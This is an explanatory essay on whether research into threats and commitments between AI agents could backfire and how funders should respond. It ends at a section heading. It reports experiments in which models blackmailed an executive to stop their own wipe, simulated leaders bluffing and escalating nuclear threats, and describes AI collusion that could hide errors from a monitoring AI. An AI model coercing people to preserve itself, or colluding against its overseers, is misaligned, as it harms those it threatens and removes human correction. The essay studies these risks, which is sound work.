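# Whether research on threats between AI systems could do more harm than good, and how funders should respond

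## What is research on threats between AI systems, and how could it backfire?

Research on threats between AI systems studies how advanced AI agents might bargain with one another, commit themselves to demands, and use threats. Researchers hope to prevent destructive conflict between systems that may one day control weapons, power grids or large sums of money for different owners. The work is a small part of cooperative AI, a field that studies how AI agents cooperate and why they fail to. Much of it is still theory, because agents with different owners have only begun to interact. Most groups of AI agents today work for a single operator, according to *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a 2026 call for research proposals from the Cooperative AI Foundation.

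Making each AI system obedient to its owner would not remove the problem. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that two agents that faithfully serve people with opposed interests can still end up in conflict.

### Why bargaining fails

Fighting is wasteful, so it is puzzling that anyone fights when a deal is available. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein approaches this puzzle with the standard model, the political scientist James Fearon's bargaining model of war. Two parties want shares of the same pot, and they can either agree on a split or fight. If they fight, each has some chance of taking the whole pot, minus what is lost in the fighting.

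To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose the pot is worth 100, each side has an even chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. War is then worth 40 to each (half of 100, minus 10), so both do better with any split that gives each more than 40. But if both are overconfident and each puts its own chance of winning at 80 per cent, each expects 70 from a war, and no division of 100 gives 70 to both. Goldstein, who writes about war between AI and humanity, names this kind of disagreement as one cause of war. The other is that the parties may agree on a split but not trust each other to keep to it.

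Commitments seem to solve that lack of trust. A commitment binds an agent, or a successor it builds, to a later course of action. People make commitments through contracts and penalty clauses, but an AI might have stronger means. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni gives the example of an AI that deploys subagents bound to instructions that outsiders can audit. He also counts a change to an agent's own values as a commitment. Hammond and colleagues add that a machine could bind itself to erase a secret, whereas people cannot forget at will.

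But the same ability makes threats work. A threat is a declared intention to harm a target unless it concedes, when carrying it out would also leave the threatener worse off. For example, an AI might tell a rival firm's AI to give up a contract or lose the servers it runs on. If the rival refuses, attacking would bring the threatener only expense and perhaps retaliation, so the rival has good reason to think the threat is a bluff. A threat is credible when the target has reason to believe the threatener will carry it out, and commitment supplies that reason. If the first AI has already handed the attack over to a subagent that nobody can recall, the rival has reason to expect an attack if it refuses.

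Hammond and colleagues therefore call the power to make credible commitments "dual-use", and give the example of Perimeter, often known as Dead Hand. The Soviet Union built this automated system during the Cold War. It was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch even if the country's leaders could no longer order one. It deterred because it was automatic and hard to override, but for the same reason there would have been little chance to stop a launch triggered by a false alarm.

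### Two demands for 60 per cent

Bargaining can break down even when nobody sets out to threaten anyone. DiGiovanni describes two AIs that contest a resource. Each can lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of it, but the other can verify this only after a delay. During that delay, both lock in their demands. The demands add up to 120 per cent of the resource, and neither successor can give way. If one AI had seen the other's commitment first, it could have settled for the remaining 40 per cent, which is a poor deal but may well be better than a fight.

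Neither AI has to be reckless for this to happen. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the resource is worth 100 and that a fight leaves each side with 20. An AI that stays flexible gets 40 against a rival that has locked in 60, and 50 against a rival that has also stayed flexible. An AI that locks in 60 gets 60 against a flexible rival and 20 against a locked one. If *p* is the chance that the rival has locked, locking yields 60 − 40*p* on average and staying flexible yields 50 − 10*p*, so locking is better whenever *p* is below one third. Two AIs that each put the chance at one quarter will both lock, expecting to get 2.5 more than they would by staying flexible, and both will end up with 20.

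The party that commits first, and is seen to do so, has an advantage because the slower party then has to adapt. This could set off a scramble to commit first, which Daniel Kokotajlo named a "commitment race" in 2019, a term Hammond and colleagues mention.

To avoid this problem, each AI could commit to demand 60 per cent *unless* it finds that the other has made an incompatible commitment. DiGiovanni argues that this might fail. An AI that backs down when it meets a high demand gives others a reason to make high demands, and an AI that foresees this may prefer to commit unconditionally. His argument seems right, since the outcome depends on what each AI expects of the other.

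### Who does the research

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a London charity, is the group most closely identified with this work and published DiGiovanni's agenda in April 2026. It works on the worst outcomes advanced AI might cause, particularly s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a very large scale. Its *2025 Plans* describe conflict as a long-standing concern for that reason. DiGiovanni's agenda focuses on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies.

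Some of this research is theoretical, such as working out the conditions under which each AI, looking only to its own interests, would agree to bargain in the safer way. Other work tests current models. DiGiovanni wants to know whether a model recommends irreversible commitments without first considering more robust alternatives. He plans to start with chat conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to subagents. The Center is also preparing proposals for the technical staff at AI companies who decide how to train and deploy models. It would ask them only to avoid closing off safer ways of bargaining where keeping them open is easy.

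This research is at an early stage. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports that the Center had posted a brief report on its first tests of models' willingness to make unwise commitments and was building a benchmark for reasoning about the subject, but that its "very limited capacity" was holding the agenda back. One of its eight summer fellows was working on safe Pareto improvements. The Center scheduled a four-week online course for August 2026, partly to find potential hires.

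The Cooperative AI Foundation works on a wider range of topics and does much of its work by funding academics. The Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) lists $500,000 over 2021 to 2025 for a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University where Vincent Conitzer works on the game theory of cooperation between machines, and $450,000 for a project at the University of Washington and Berkeley on how language models negotiate. A later list, Cooperative AI Foundation (2025), includes 639,830 Swedish kronor for a project much closer to threats, in which Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University will measure how capable AI systems are of coercion. It also includes £74,344 for the Center on Long-Term Risk to study how models acquire goals such as spite.

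Researchers elsewhere also run experiments. In one from 2024, described by Hammond and colleagues, Rivera and colleagues let language models control eight simulated nations. All five models escalated in some form, even when the scenario started out neutral and peaceful options were available. Those models are now old, and a simulated war with nothing at stake is weak evidence about a real one.

There seems to be no published headcount or budget for research on AI threats as such, and the figures that do exist cover wider programmes:

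- The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) asked donors for $400,000 towards its 2026 budget, much of it for unrelated work on the personalities that models develop in training.
- The Cooperative AI Foundation awarded new grants of £657,000 in 2024, according to Tilli (2025), in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*.
- In June 2026 the Foundation joined Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and the British research agency ARIA in a call worth up to $10 million, which Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced. Single awards can reach $1 million, and the organisers expected to decide in autumn 2026.

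The last of these sums is by far the largest, but the call covers the safety of interacting agents in general, including monitoring and secure infrastructure. Work on threats is probably still limited to a few specialists and some academic projects. They have links to the companies that build the systems, though. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* has 44 authors, including people at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta.

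### What it means to backfire

Backfire risk is the chance that work meant to reduce a harm increases that harm or causes another. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which does this research, warns that intuitive approaches can have unintended consequences and that interventions like its own "could make things worse". It planned to spend part of 2026 studying how this could happen.

DiGiovanni names two ways an attempt to reduce conflict can go wrong, and the contest over 60 per cent illustrates both. Suppose researchers persuade a developer to make its AI less demanding, so it asks for 40 per cent. Deadlock becomes less likely, but a rival that learns of the change can safely take the other 60. If the developer then makes its AI firmer to prevent exploitation, the two sides are more likely to commit to demands that cannot both be met.

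Sign uncertainty means not knowing whether an action's total effect is good or bad. Most donors to good causes face a milder doubt, about how large the effect will be. Someone who pays for a vaccination programme may not know whether it will prevent a hundred cases or ten thousand, but hardly doubts that fewer people will fall ill. With research on threats, sign uncertainty can arise because funders don't know what the research will cause, or because they are unsure how to value what it causes.

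Suppose somebody publishes a faster way for one AI to verify another's commitments. In DiGiovanni's example, this could prevent a fight by closing the gap in which both AIs lock in their demands. But the same tool would also let a threatener prove to its target that a threat is real. Whether publishing it does more good than harm depends on who uses it, for what purpose and how soon, which nobody knows in advance.

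Even if people could predict the effects of this research perfectly, they could still disagree about whether those effects were good, and further study of AI would not settle the matter. Suppose everyone accepts a forecast that a piece of research will make targets concede more readily, which will cut the number of threats that AI systems carry out from ten a year to five but raise the threateners' share of disputed resources from 20 per cent to 40. How people judge this will depend on their worldview, which here means their moral commitments and their attitudes to risk and evidence. Someone with a suffering-focused view, which gives preventing severe suffering priority over creating happiness or other goods, may well welcome the forecast if the threats would have caused such suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk leans this way. According to its *About us* page, its main ethical concern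 is to reduce involuntary suffering, though it combines this with other values and an emphasis on cooperation. Someone who cares most about who ends up in control, or who thinks it wrong to reward extortion, may find the same forecast appalling.

Some worldviews instead imply that the research is useless, which is easy to mistake for opposition to it. Somebody who thinks that AI systems will never hold this kind of power would call a grant for the work a waste because the money could have done some good elsewhere, not because the research would make the world worse. On an invented scale where +10 is a large benefit and −10 an equally large harm, this person puts the research at 0. That score is a reason for a funder to spend its money on something else, but a score of −10 would be a reason to want the work stopped even if another funder were paying.

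This research could do harm in three ways. First, published work on credible threats could help someone make them, which would make it an information hazard (a risk of harm from the spread of true information). Second, the research could produce a capability spillover, a gain in general AI ability from safety research, and so speed up AI development or strengthen coercion. Third, a method for making conflict less destructive could change how AIs bargain. For example, they might demand more if a failed negotiation would do them less harm.

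## Could publishing the research help someone make threats?

Discussions of information hazards usually start with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which divides them into many types. A few of these types fit research on threats well.

An idea hazard exists when a general idea is dangerous even without the details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. In research on threats, the dangerous idea might be that an AI can make a threat credible by handing the attack over to a subagent that nobody can call back.

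A paper can create an attention hazard even when its ideas are already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from, and a paper that singles out the most effective ones saves them the search. Bostrom adds that the better defenders become at finding their own worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an attacker.

A data hazard comes from specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. The nearest equivalent in this research would be a usable method, such as working code that lets one AI prove to another that it cannot back down.

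Bostrom does not estimate how common or serious these harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of knowledge. He says only that "one likes to believe" that research into a risk tends to reduce it.

### When a threat pays

A simple model helps show what such research could change. Suppose a threatener is committed to attacking if the target refuses. It gains *g* if the target concedes and loses *c* if it has to carry out the threat. If the target concedes with probability *q*, the threatener's expected gain is *qg* − (1 − *q*)*c*, which is positive when *q* is greater than *c*/(*g* + *c*).

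With invented values of 10 for *g* and 5 for *c*, the threatener breaks even when *q* is one third. If *q* is 0.3, it expects to lose 0.5, and if *q* is 0.4, it expects to gain 1. So a finding that makes targets only slightly more likely to concede could turn an expected loss into an expected gain. Research that helps targets refuse has the opposite effect.

However, helping targets refuse prevents attacks only if it makes them firm enough to deter the threatener from making threats at all. With the same numbers, a self-interested threatener that knows *q* makes no threats when *q* is below one third, so it never has to attack. When *q* is 0.9, it makes threats and carries out one in ten. If research then lowers *q* to 0.5, the threatener's expected gain falls from 8.5 to 2.5, but it still gains by making threats and now carries out half of them.

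Research can also change how much a threatener stands to lose. Bostrom describes an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, whose work founded much of the modern theory of threats. A threat to launch a nuclear war is hard to believe because carrying it out would be ruinous, but a state can instead threaten to do something that only raises the risk of war, such as putting its forces on high alert. In the invented example, a threatener that threatens only a one-in-five chance of attack cuts its expected loss from 5 to 1, and the break-even value of *q* drops from one third to one eleventh. The target has more reason to believe such a threat but less to fear from it, which may lower the actual value of *q* too.

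Threats of this kind depend on uncertainty about how the parties would behave in a crisis. Bostrom points out that information that removes this uncertainty could undermine such threats. A careful study of how AI systems behave under pressure might therefore weaken some threats and strengthen others.

### Which published results raise *q*?

Some findings would be useful to someone making threats. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggests that nuclear threats may be more credible when automated systems back them, because people then have less control. This work provides some evidence for the logic behind the Soviet Dead Hand.

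Payne's own findings point both ways. He had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intended action and separately chose their real one, so they could bluff. There were 268 moves at the nuclear level, including alerts and posturing as well as attacks, and the opponent de-escalated after only 25 per cent of them. In the few cases where deterrence worked, the threatener had already shown that it would follow through.

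A threatener could learn from this to build a record of carrying out its threats, which would raise *q*. It could also learn that threats seldom work. If *q* were 0.25, the threatener in the invented example would lose 1.25 on average. But 0.25 is a rough proxy for *q*, since a player that de-escalates has not necessarily given the threatener what it wanted.

Theory is harder to sort because the same result can help both sides. A proof that visible, irreversible commitments are believable helps a threatener that wants to commit to attacking and a target that wants to commit to refusing. Which side benefits more depends on who commits first and who can show it. Surrogate goals, which would give threateners something harmless to threaten, may leave *q* unchanged but reduce the damage when a threat is carried out. Practical methods for proving a commitment are probably the results most likely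 to help threateners, who could use them without winning an argument about theory.

### What people could learn

Most of the general ideas have long been available to human readers. Schelling published his main works on commitment and threats in 1960 and 1966, and a government or a criminal gang does not need AI research to learn that it can benefit from removing its own option to back down. New work could still draw attention to AI as a good tool for making threats. Publishing a usable method would help someone make threats more than that attention would, though perhaps not until AI agents routinely make binding deals for different owners.

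The best-known attempt to suppress an idea about AI threats went badly. In 2010 a user called Roko posted an argument on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, that a powerful future AI might punish people who had known it could exist but had not helped create it. The supposed threat could influence only people who had heard of it. Bostrom makes the same point about ordinary blackmail, which cannot work while the target doesn't know what the blackmailer knows.

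Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the forum, deleted the post and banned discussion of it for several years. The argument became famous as "Roko's basilisk", and the ban featured heavily in press coverage of it. Few people seem to have found the argument convincing. By the time such an AI existed, people would already have helped or not, so punishing them would use resources without gaining the AI anything. It would have a reason to punish them only if it had somehow committed itself to doing so and people in the past had been able to foresee that commitment.

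Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary may infer that the idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

These cases are weaker evidence than they look, because nobody knows how widely Roko's post would have spread if Yudkowsky had left it alone, and successful suppression leaves no famous examples. They do suggest that publicly deleting something people have already read is a poor way to contain it. Withholding a result before release, as a publication review might, would not draw attention to it in the same way.

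The episode may also have done harm by discouraging research. Bostrom observes that serious academics sometimes avoid topics that attract cranks to protect their reputations, so important areas can go unstudied. The basilisk's fame probably made AI blackmail look like one of those topics, though nobody seems to have measured this.

### What AI developers could learn

Researchers usually want to attract developers' attention. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published experiments in 2025 in which AI models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail. In one version, a model working through a company's emails found that an executive was about to wipe it and that he was having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him unless he called off the wipe. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team saying the point was to have results "visceral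 enough to land with people", particularly policymakers.

The experiments also revealed a problem that Anthropic could try to fix. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's attempts. Anthropic first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted similar temptations. Across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, this lowered the model's average rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the transcripts also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised people facing ethical dilemmas, worked about as well as the best set of transcripts. Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, scored zero for misconduct on the blackmail tests and others like them, though Kutasov and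 colleagues say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations the tests miss.

This benefit does not depend on *q*, because training of this kind reduces the number of AI systems willing to make threats, however their targets would respond. Anthropic could have retrained its own models without telling anyone, so publication mainly gave other developers the chance to do the same.

Developers might also learn the wrong lesson. In Payne's crises without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models because its opponents came to expect it to hold back. With a deadline, it escalated sharply and won six of eight games. A company that sells negotiating agents wants them to win, so it could take this as a reason to train them to be more aggressive, though this is a guess about motives.

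### What models could learn from the text

Research papers also end up in the text that AI models learn from. A language model first learns to predict large amounts of text, which is called pretraining, and post-training then shapes how it behaves. Some researchers worry about self-fulfilling misalignment, in which a model trained on text about AIs deceiving and threatening people starts to act that way.

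In 2025 Anthropic ran an early test, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, summarises in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. The researchers trained one version of Claude on invented documents that described it as constantly cheating on its tasks, and another on documents that said it never cheats. The first version cheated more, but later training that addressed the model's behaviour removed most of the difference.

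In *Alignment Pretraining*, a larger experiment, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and varied only the material about AI in the training text. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. In one model's documents AIs behaved badly, and in the other's they behaved well.

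The team then gave the models 4,174 scenarios with a choice between a good action and a tempting bad one. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, which came from articles and similar sources. The other 1,503 came from textbook material that the documents did not cover. The models chose the bad action at these rates before post-training:

| What the model read | Scenarios like those in the documents | Scenarios the documents did not cover |
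|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Training on text about AI does seem to have affected these models, since the one trained on little of it behaved better on both sets of scenarios. But the documents about bad behaviour increased misbehaviour by only six points on the scenarios they covered, and not at all on the others. After post-training, the model trained on those documents behaved slightly better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to train away later. When they added the documents late in training instead, some of the harm lasted.

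Tice and colleagues got even these effects by adding about 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of bad behaviour during pretraining, which is 250,000 times the length of a 20,000-token research paper. The models were also small, and choosing between two written options is very different from threatening somebody.

The AI Futures Project argues that none of this should stop people from writing about dangerous AI. In its view, post-training matters far more than pretraining, and any single text is "a drop in the ocean". It adds that developers could remove such text from their training data if the problem proved real. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* leaves stories of AI doom out of its main list for similar reasons.

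OpenAI tested part of this reply in March 2026 in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, using a larger model similar in size to its o4-mini. Researchers trained copies of the model on 230,000 of the documents that Tice and colleagues had released, then trained the copies to reason about mathematics and code, with no safety training. The documents still made a small difference on the original scenarios, but almost none in realistic conversations or in tasks where the model acted as an agent.

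The blackmail test was one of the exceptions. The copy trained on text about well-behaved AIs did better than the copy trained on text about badly behaved ones, but both did better than a copy trained on neither. The researchers suspect that training on any text about the subject made the ethical issue stand out more to the model.

Kutasov and colleagues were less reassuring about how far later training can be relied on. They think Claude 4 resorted to blackmail mainly because its safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations, so when it had to act as an agent, it fell back on expectations from pretraining, most likely learned from science fiction. In another of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on stories of admirable AIs, together with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow,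 cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, and further training did not erase the benefits of such documents. Anthropic's public statement was less guarded. Gulf News reported, in *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, that the company traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil.

The sceptics are therefore probably right about situations that later training covers, but less so about others. Bargaining between AI agents with different owners is still rare, so post-training may cover it poorly. The effects of post-training can also wear off. According to an online summary of *Alignment Pretraining*, when the finished models were trained further on harmless material, their behaviour drifted back towards what it had been before post-training.

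Even so, a few technical papers are unlikely to make a model more inclined to threaten. A model could more plausibly learn how to threaten from them, but these experiments did not measure that. Tice and colleagues note that careful filtering can keep a model from learning about a particular technical topic, so a developer could leave a method for proving commitments out of the training data. That would not help much if the model could look the method up online.

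### Would capable systems find the ideas anyway?

The main defence of publishing is that an AI able to make serious threats could also work out how to make them on its own. Today's models provide some evidence for this. In tests, Anthropic gave models a goal and left compromising information within reach, and some of the models used it to make a threat.

Payne's models handled threats with some skill. They reasoned explicitly about commitment in 62 to 85 per cent of games, depending on the model, and both sides made nuclear signals in 95 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was "a tool, not just a trait". Claude Sonnet 4 usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, which built trust, and then often went further than it had announced once the crisis became serious.

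But Payne gave the models a list of moves that included nuclear threats, and he told them that one of the leaders was unpredictable. Their training text also almost certainly covered Schelling's ideas, and Payne remarks that some of their reasoning could have come straight from Schelling's pages. So the simulations are good evidence that models can use published ideas about threats, but much weaker evidence that they would have invented those ideas themselves. A better test, which nobody seems to have run, would be to remove the literature on threats from a model's training text, much as Tice and colleagues removed discussion of AI, and see whether the model still produced the same tactics.

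A model can also know about threats without being able to make them work. Payne's models threatened constantly, but their opponents usually escalated in response, and no model chose any of the eight options for making a concession. More capable models have since appeared and may do better, but a threatener with the skills of Payne's models could have learned a lot from research on what makes a target give in.

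Publishing a method can also do harm even if AI systems would have found it five years later, because it gives threateners five extra years to use it, possibly before anyone has prepared a defence. Bostrom similarly argues that a country far ahead in conventional weapons might have been unwise to rush to invent the fission bomb, even if its rivals would have built one eventually.

Another weakness of the defence is that if capable systems would discover how to make threats without help, they might also discover how to resist them or bargain more safely, which would leave less reason to fund the research at all. Supporters can reply that safer ways of bargaining have to be in place before AI systems start making commitments, because a system that has committed to a demand may be unable to switch to a better method it finds later. This is a good reason to develop such methods early, but it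 does not show that researchers need to publish ways of making threats more credible to do so.

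## Could the research speed up AI development or strengthen coercion?

Research on bargaining could make AI systems more capable in general, even if nobody used it to threaten anyone. For example, researchers who want to measure how well a model reasons about negotiation might write a set of questions and a way to score the answers, which developers could then use for training. If the questions demand careful argument or long-range planning, a model trained to answer them may also get better at other work that needs those skills, including AI research.

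DiGiovanni is developing a benchmark that could speed up AI development. He wants to learn which parts of his research on safe Pareto improvements he can hand over to AI models. The tasks include noticing where a document confuses two concepts, telling a serious objection from a superficial one, and fixing errors in theoretical claims. He has found current models mostly poor at reasoning about the subject, even with plenty of background material. But very few of these skills are specific to bargaining, and a model that learned them would probably be a better research assistant in many other fields. DiGiovanni recognises this danger and plans to keep the benchmark in-house for now.

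Spillovers can also happen without a benchmark. In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) discuss how alignment work, which tries to get AI systems to act as their developers intend, makes existing systems more useful, and people can then use them to build better ones. Such work can also make others more interested in building capable AI. For example, an experiment meant to warn about ruthless AI negotiators might persuade a company that they are worth buying.

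### Measuring spillovers

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) proposed judging safety work by its effect on the balance between safety and general capabilities. They compared two ways of improving a model's score on a safety test, one that leaves its general ability unchanged and one that raises its ability too. The second may not make the model safer overall, because greater ability can help it avoid accidents but can also make it more destructive. They therefore asked researchers to measure the effects on both safety and capabilities, and to show that safety had improved more.

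Hendrycks and Mazeika also wrote a questionnaire in which researchers describe how their own paper might speed up progress in general capabilities, whether it helps with goals such as reasoning or planning, and whether general cognitive ability predicts the skill being studied. Research that trains agents to negotiate over many rounds would do badly on the question about planning. Hendrycks and Mazeika still listed cooperative AI among the areas worth pursuing, provided it limits its effect on general capabilities. They rated it important and neglected but hard to make progress on.

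Both men later helped test how closely safety benchmarks track general ability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) scored the general ability of 26 chat models by combining each model's results on 12 standard tests. They then checked whether the models that scored higher also ranked higher on safety tests.

More capable models usually scored higher on ETHICS, which tests knowledge of everyday moral norms, with a correlation of 0.82 (1 would mean identical rankings). The correlation was 0.78 for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that researchers use to study how people might supervise AIs more expert than themselves. But it was −0.50 for MACHIAVELLI, which measures harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text adventure games, so more capable models tended to behave worse.

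Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of what a model knows may correlate more closely with its ability than scores on tests of how it tends to behave, but they warn against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation. If the distinction holds for bargaining research, DiGiovanni's benchmark of research tasks carries more risk than his tests of whether models endorse rash commitments. He is considering MACHIAVELLI as a setting for later versions of the commitment tests.

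These correlations show only that more capable models score higher on some safety tests. They don't measure spillovers, because a developer could train a model to pass such a test without improving it in any other way. The models are also old now. A more direct check would be to train a copy of a current model on the bargaining material and see whether it improves on unrelated tests of reasoning and planning.

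### How much acceleration would outweigh the benefit?

Faster AI development leaves people less time to prepare for dangerous systems, and this harm could outweigh a project's benefits. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a programme of bargaining research lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, but each lost day of preparation raises it by 0.001 points. If the research also brings advanced AI forward by ten days, its benefit disappears. At thirty days, the research raises the chance of catastrophe by 0.02 points overall.

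The ten-day threshold is only as reliable as the guesses used to calculate it. If there is a one-in-ten chance that anyone will use the research, its expected benefit falls to 0.001 points, and a single day of acceleration cancels it. If the benefit stays at its original value but a day of preparation matters only a tenth as much as assumed, the threshold rises to a hundred days.

Ordinary work in this field seems unlikely to bring AI forward by ten days in 2026. Suppose, again using invented figures, that 20 people work full time on threats between AI systems and 20,000 work on making the leading models more capable. Even if each of the 20 contributed as much to capabilities as one of the 20,000, they would add 0.1 per cent to the total effort. A year of their work would then bring AI forward by about a third of a day. To reach ten days, each would have to contribute 27 times as much as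 one of the 20,000.

A single unusual result could speed up AI development much more than the average suggests. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of training on users' preferences. Some researchers regard this as safety work because it teaches a model what people want, but it can also make models more capable because users prefer smarter models. If bargaining research produced a training method that sped up a year of AI progress by 3 per cent, that alone would bring AI forward by about 11 days. The loss would be smaller if somebody else was about to discover the method anyway.

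Training methods and simulated environments for negotiating agents seem the most likely to speed up AI development. They teach agents to plan over many rounds and predict what others will do, skills that companies would pay for, and released code is easy to adopt. A public benchmark for conceptual reasoning is probably the next most risky, especially if companies use it to train AI research assistants, because the gains could feed back into AI development. Tests that detect when models make rash commitments give developers less to copy. Proofs about when agents would accept a safer way of bargaining give them almost nothing that would make a model more capable.

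So the risk of speeding up AI development is a weak objection to most research on threats, but a serious one to a project that trains more capable negotiators. Guest and colleagues note that AI companies already have strong incentives to make their systems more useful, so public funding for this may add little. Funding better negotiators may therefore do both less harm and less good than it appears.

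### Skills that serve both cooperation and coercion

Some of the skills that make agents better at cooperating also make them better at coercion, which means getting something from others through threats or force. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020), which set out much of the field's agenda, examines this problem at length. To cooperate with a party whose interests partly conflict with its own, an agent has to understand what the other wants, send messages the other will believe, and make promises it can be held to. A blackmailer can use the same skills to find its target's weaknesses and convince the target that it will carry out its threat.

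Researchers can't simply leave out coercion, because cooperation often depends on it. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of a legal contract, which lets two parties trust each other because each has accepted a penalty for breaking it. They also point out that competition between groups has been one of the main ways people and animals learned to cooperate. AI agents trained through such competition may learn to coerce outsiders while they learn to cooperate with their own side.

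Tools for making commitments can support both cooperation and coercion. In the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory, two agents would both do better if both cooperated, but each gains by cheating, whatever the other does. DiGiovanni describes a solution in which each agent commits to cooperate if and only if the other has committed to the same rule. If each can check the other's commitment, neither can gain by cheating. But an agent able to make that commitment could also commit itself to an attack.

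### Commitment races

The same tools could set off a race to commit first, like the one between the two AIs that each locked in a demand for 60 per cent. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, compares such races to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other has to swerve, but if both do this at the same moment, they crash.

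His argument concerns agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how a situation arose. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating. It will also give in to credible threats, unless it has enough reason to worry about its reputation. These agents gain by committing first, so they may commit before they have thought carefully about what to commit to.

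Even agents that only want to protect themselves can end up at war. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each commit to punish bullying but disagree about what counts as bullying, because they define a fair deal differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain.

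The two definitions can give different answers. Suppose two AIs are dividing 100 units of computing power. The first can use at most 50, and the second can use all 100. If they get nothing without a deal, the Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first about 33 and the second about 67, so each gets two thirds of the most it could use. If the first AI uses the Nash solution and the second uses Kalai–Smorodinsky, the second will consider 67 a reasonable request, but the first will see anything above 50 as bullying and will already have committed to punish it.

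One objection is that AIs clever enough to be dangerous would foresee the problem. Kokotajlo replies that agents are under pressure to commit early, before they are wise enough to do it well. Another objection is that people seldom get into damaging fights over threats, so perhaps AIs won't either. He answers that AIs could make more binding commitments than people can, and that some might be harder to retaliate against. He is not certain that the problem is large.

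It is also unclear how easy the problem of commitment races would be to solve. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, claimed that artificial superintelligence would have little trouble with it. Within days the author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposed method might stop a small overlap between two demands from turning into a disaster.

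Faster ways to verify commitments would make these races to commit first less dangerous, but other results could make them worse. Easier ways to make commitments would let more agents join, and advice about timing could add to the pressure to act early. For example, DiGiovanni says surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments, and a developer who hears this might rush to install one.

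### Cooperation against people

Better cooperation between AIs can also hurt everyone outside the agreement. Hammond and colleagues call unwanted cooperation between AI systems "AI collusion". Human collusion is usually secret, and lawyers distinguish between explicit collusion, in which the parties communicate, and tacit collusion, in which they don't. Hammond and colleagues argue that this distinction may not hold for AI agents, which can communicate in very different ways from humans. It may also be hard to say that a simple trading program intended to collude, and existing law may not cover what it did.

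The kind of conditional commitment that solves the prisoner's dilemma would also be very useful to a cartel. Suppose two AI agents set prices for rival shops, and each shop earns 10 a day if both charge high prices and 6 if both charge low prices. If only one charges low prices, it takes most of the customers and earns 12, while the other earns 2. Each shop earns more by charging low prices whatever its rival does, so both end up with 6. But if each agent can commit to high prices on condition that the other has made the same commitment, both shops earn 10 and their customers pay more. Dafoe and colleagues note that some economists and lawyers already worry that pricing algorithms could collude without communicating explicitly.

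Collusion could also weaken human control of AI. A company might use one AI to check another's work, and the check would be worthless if the two could make a reliable agreement to hide mistakes. But Hendrycks and Mazeika hope that AIs skilled at cooperation could work together to restrain one that seeks power. Whether better cooperation protects people depends largely on whether people are part of the agreement.

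### Advancing the safer tools first

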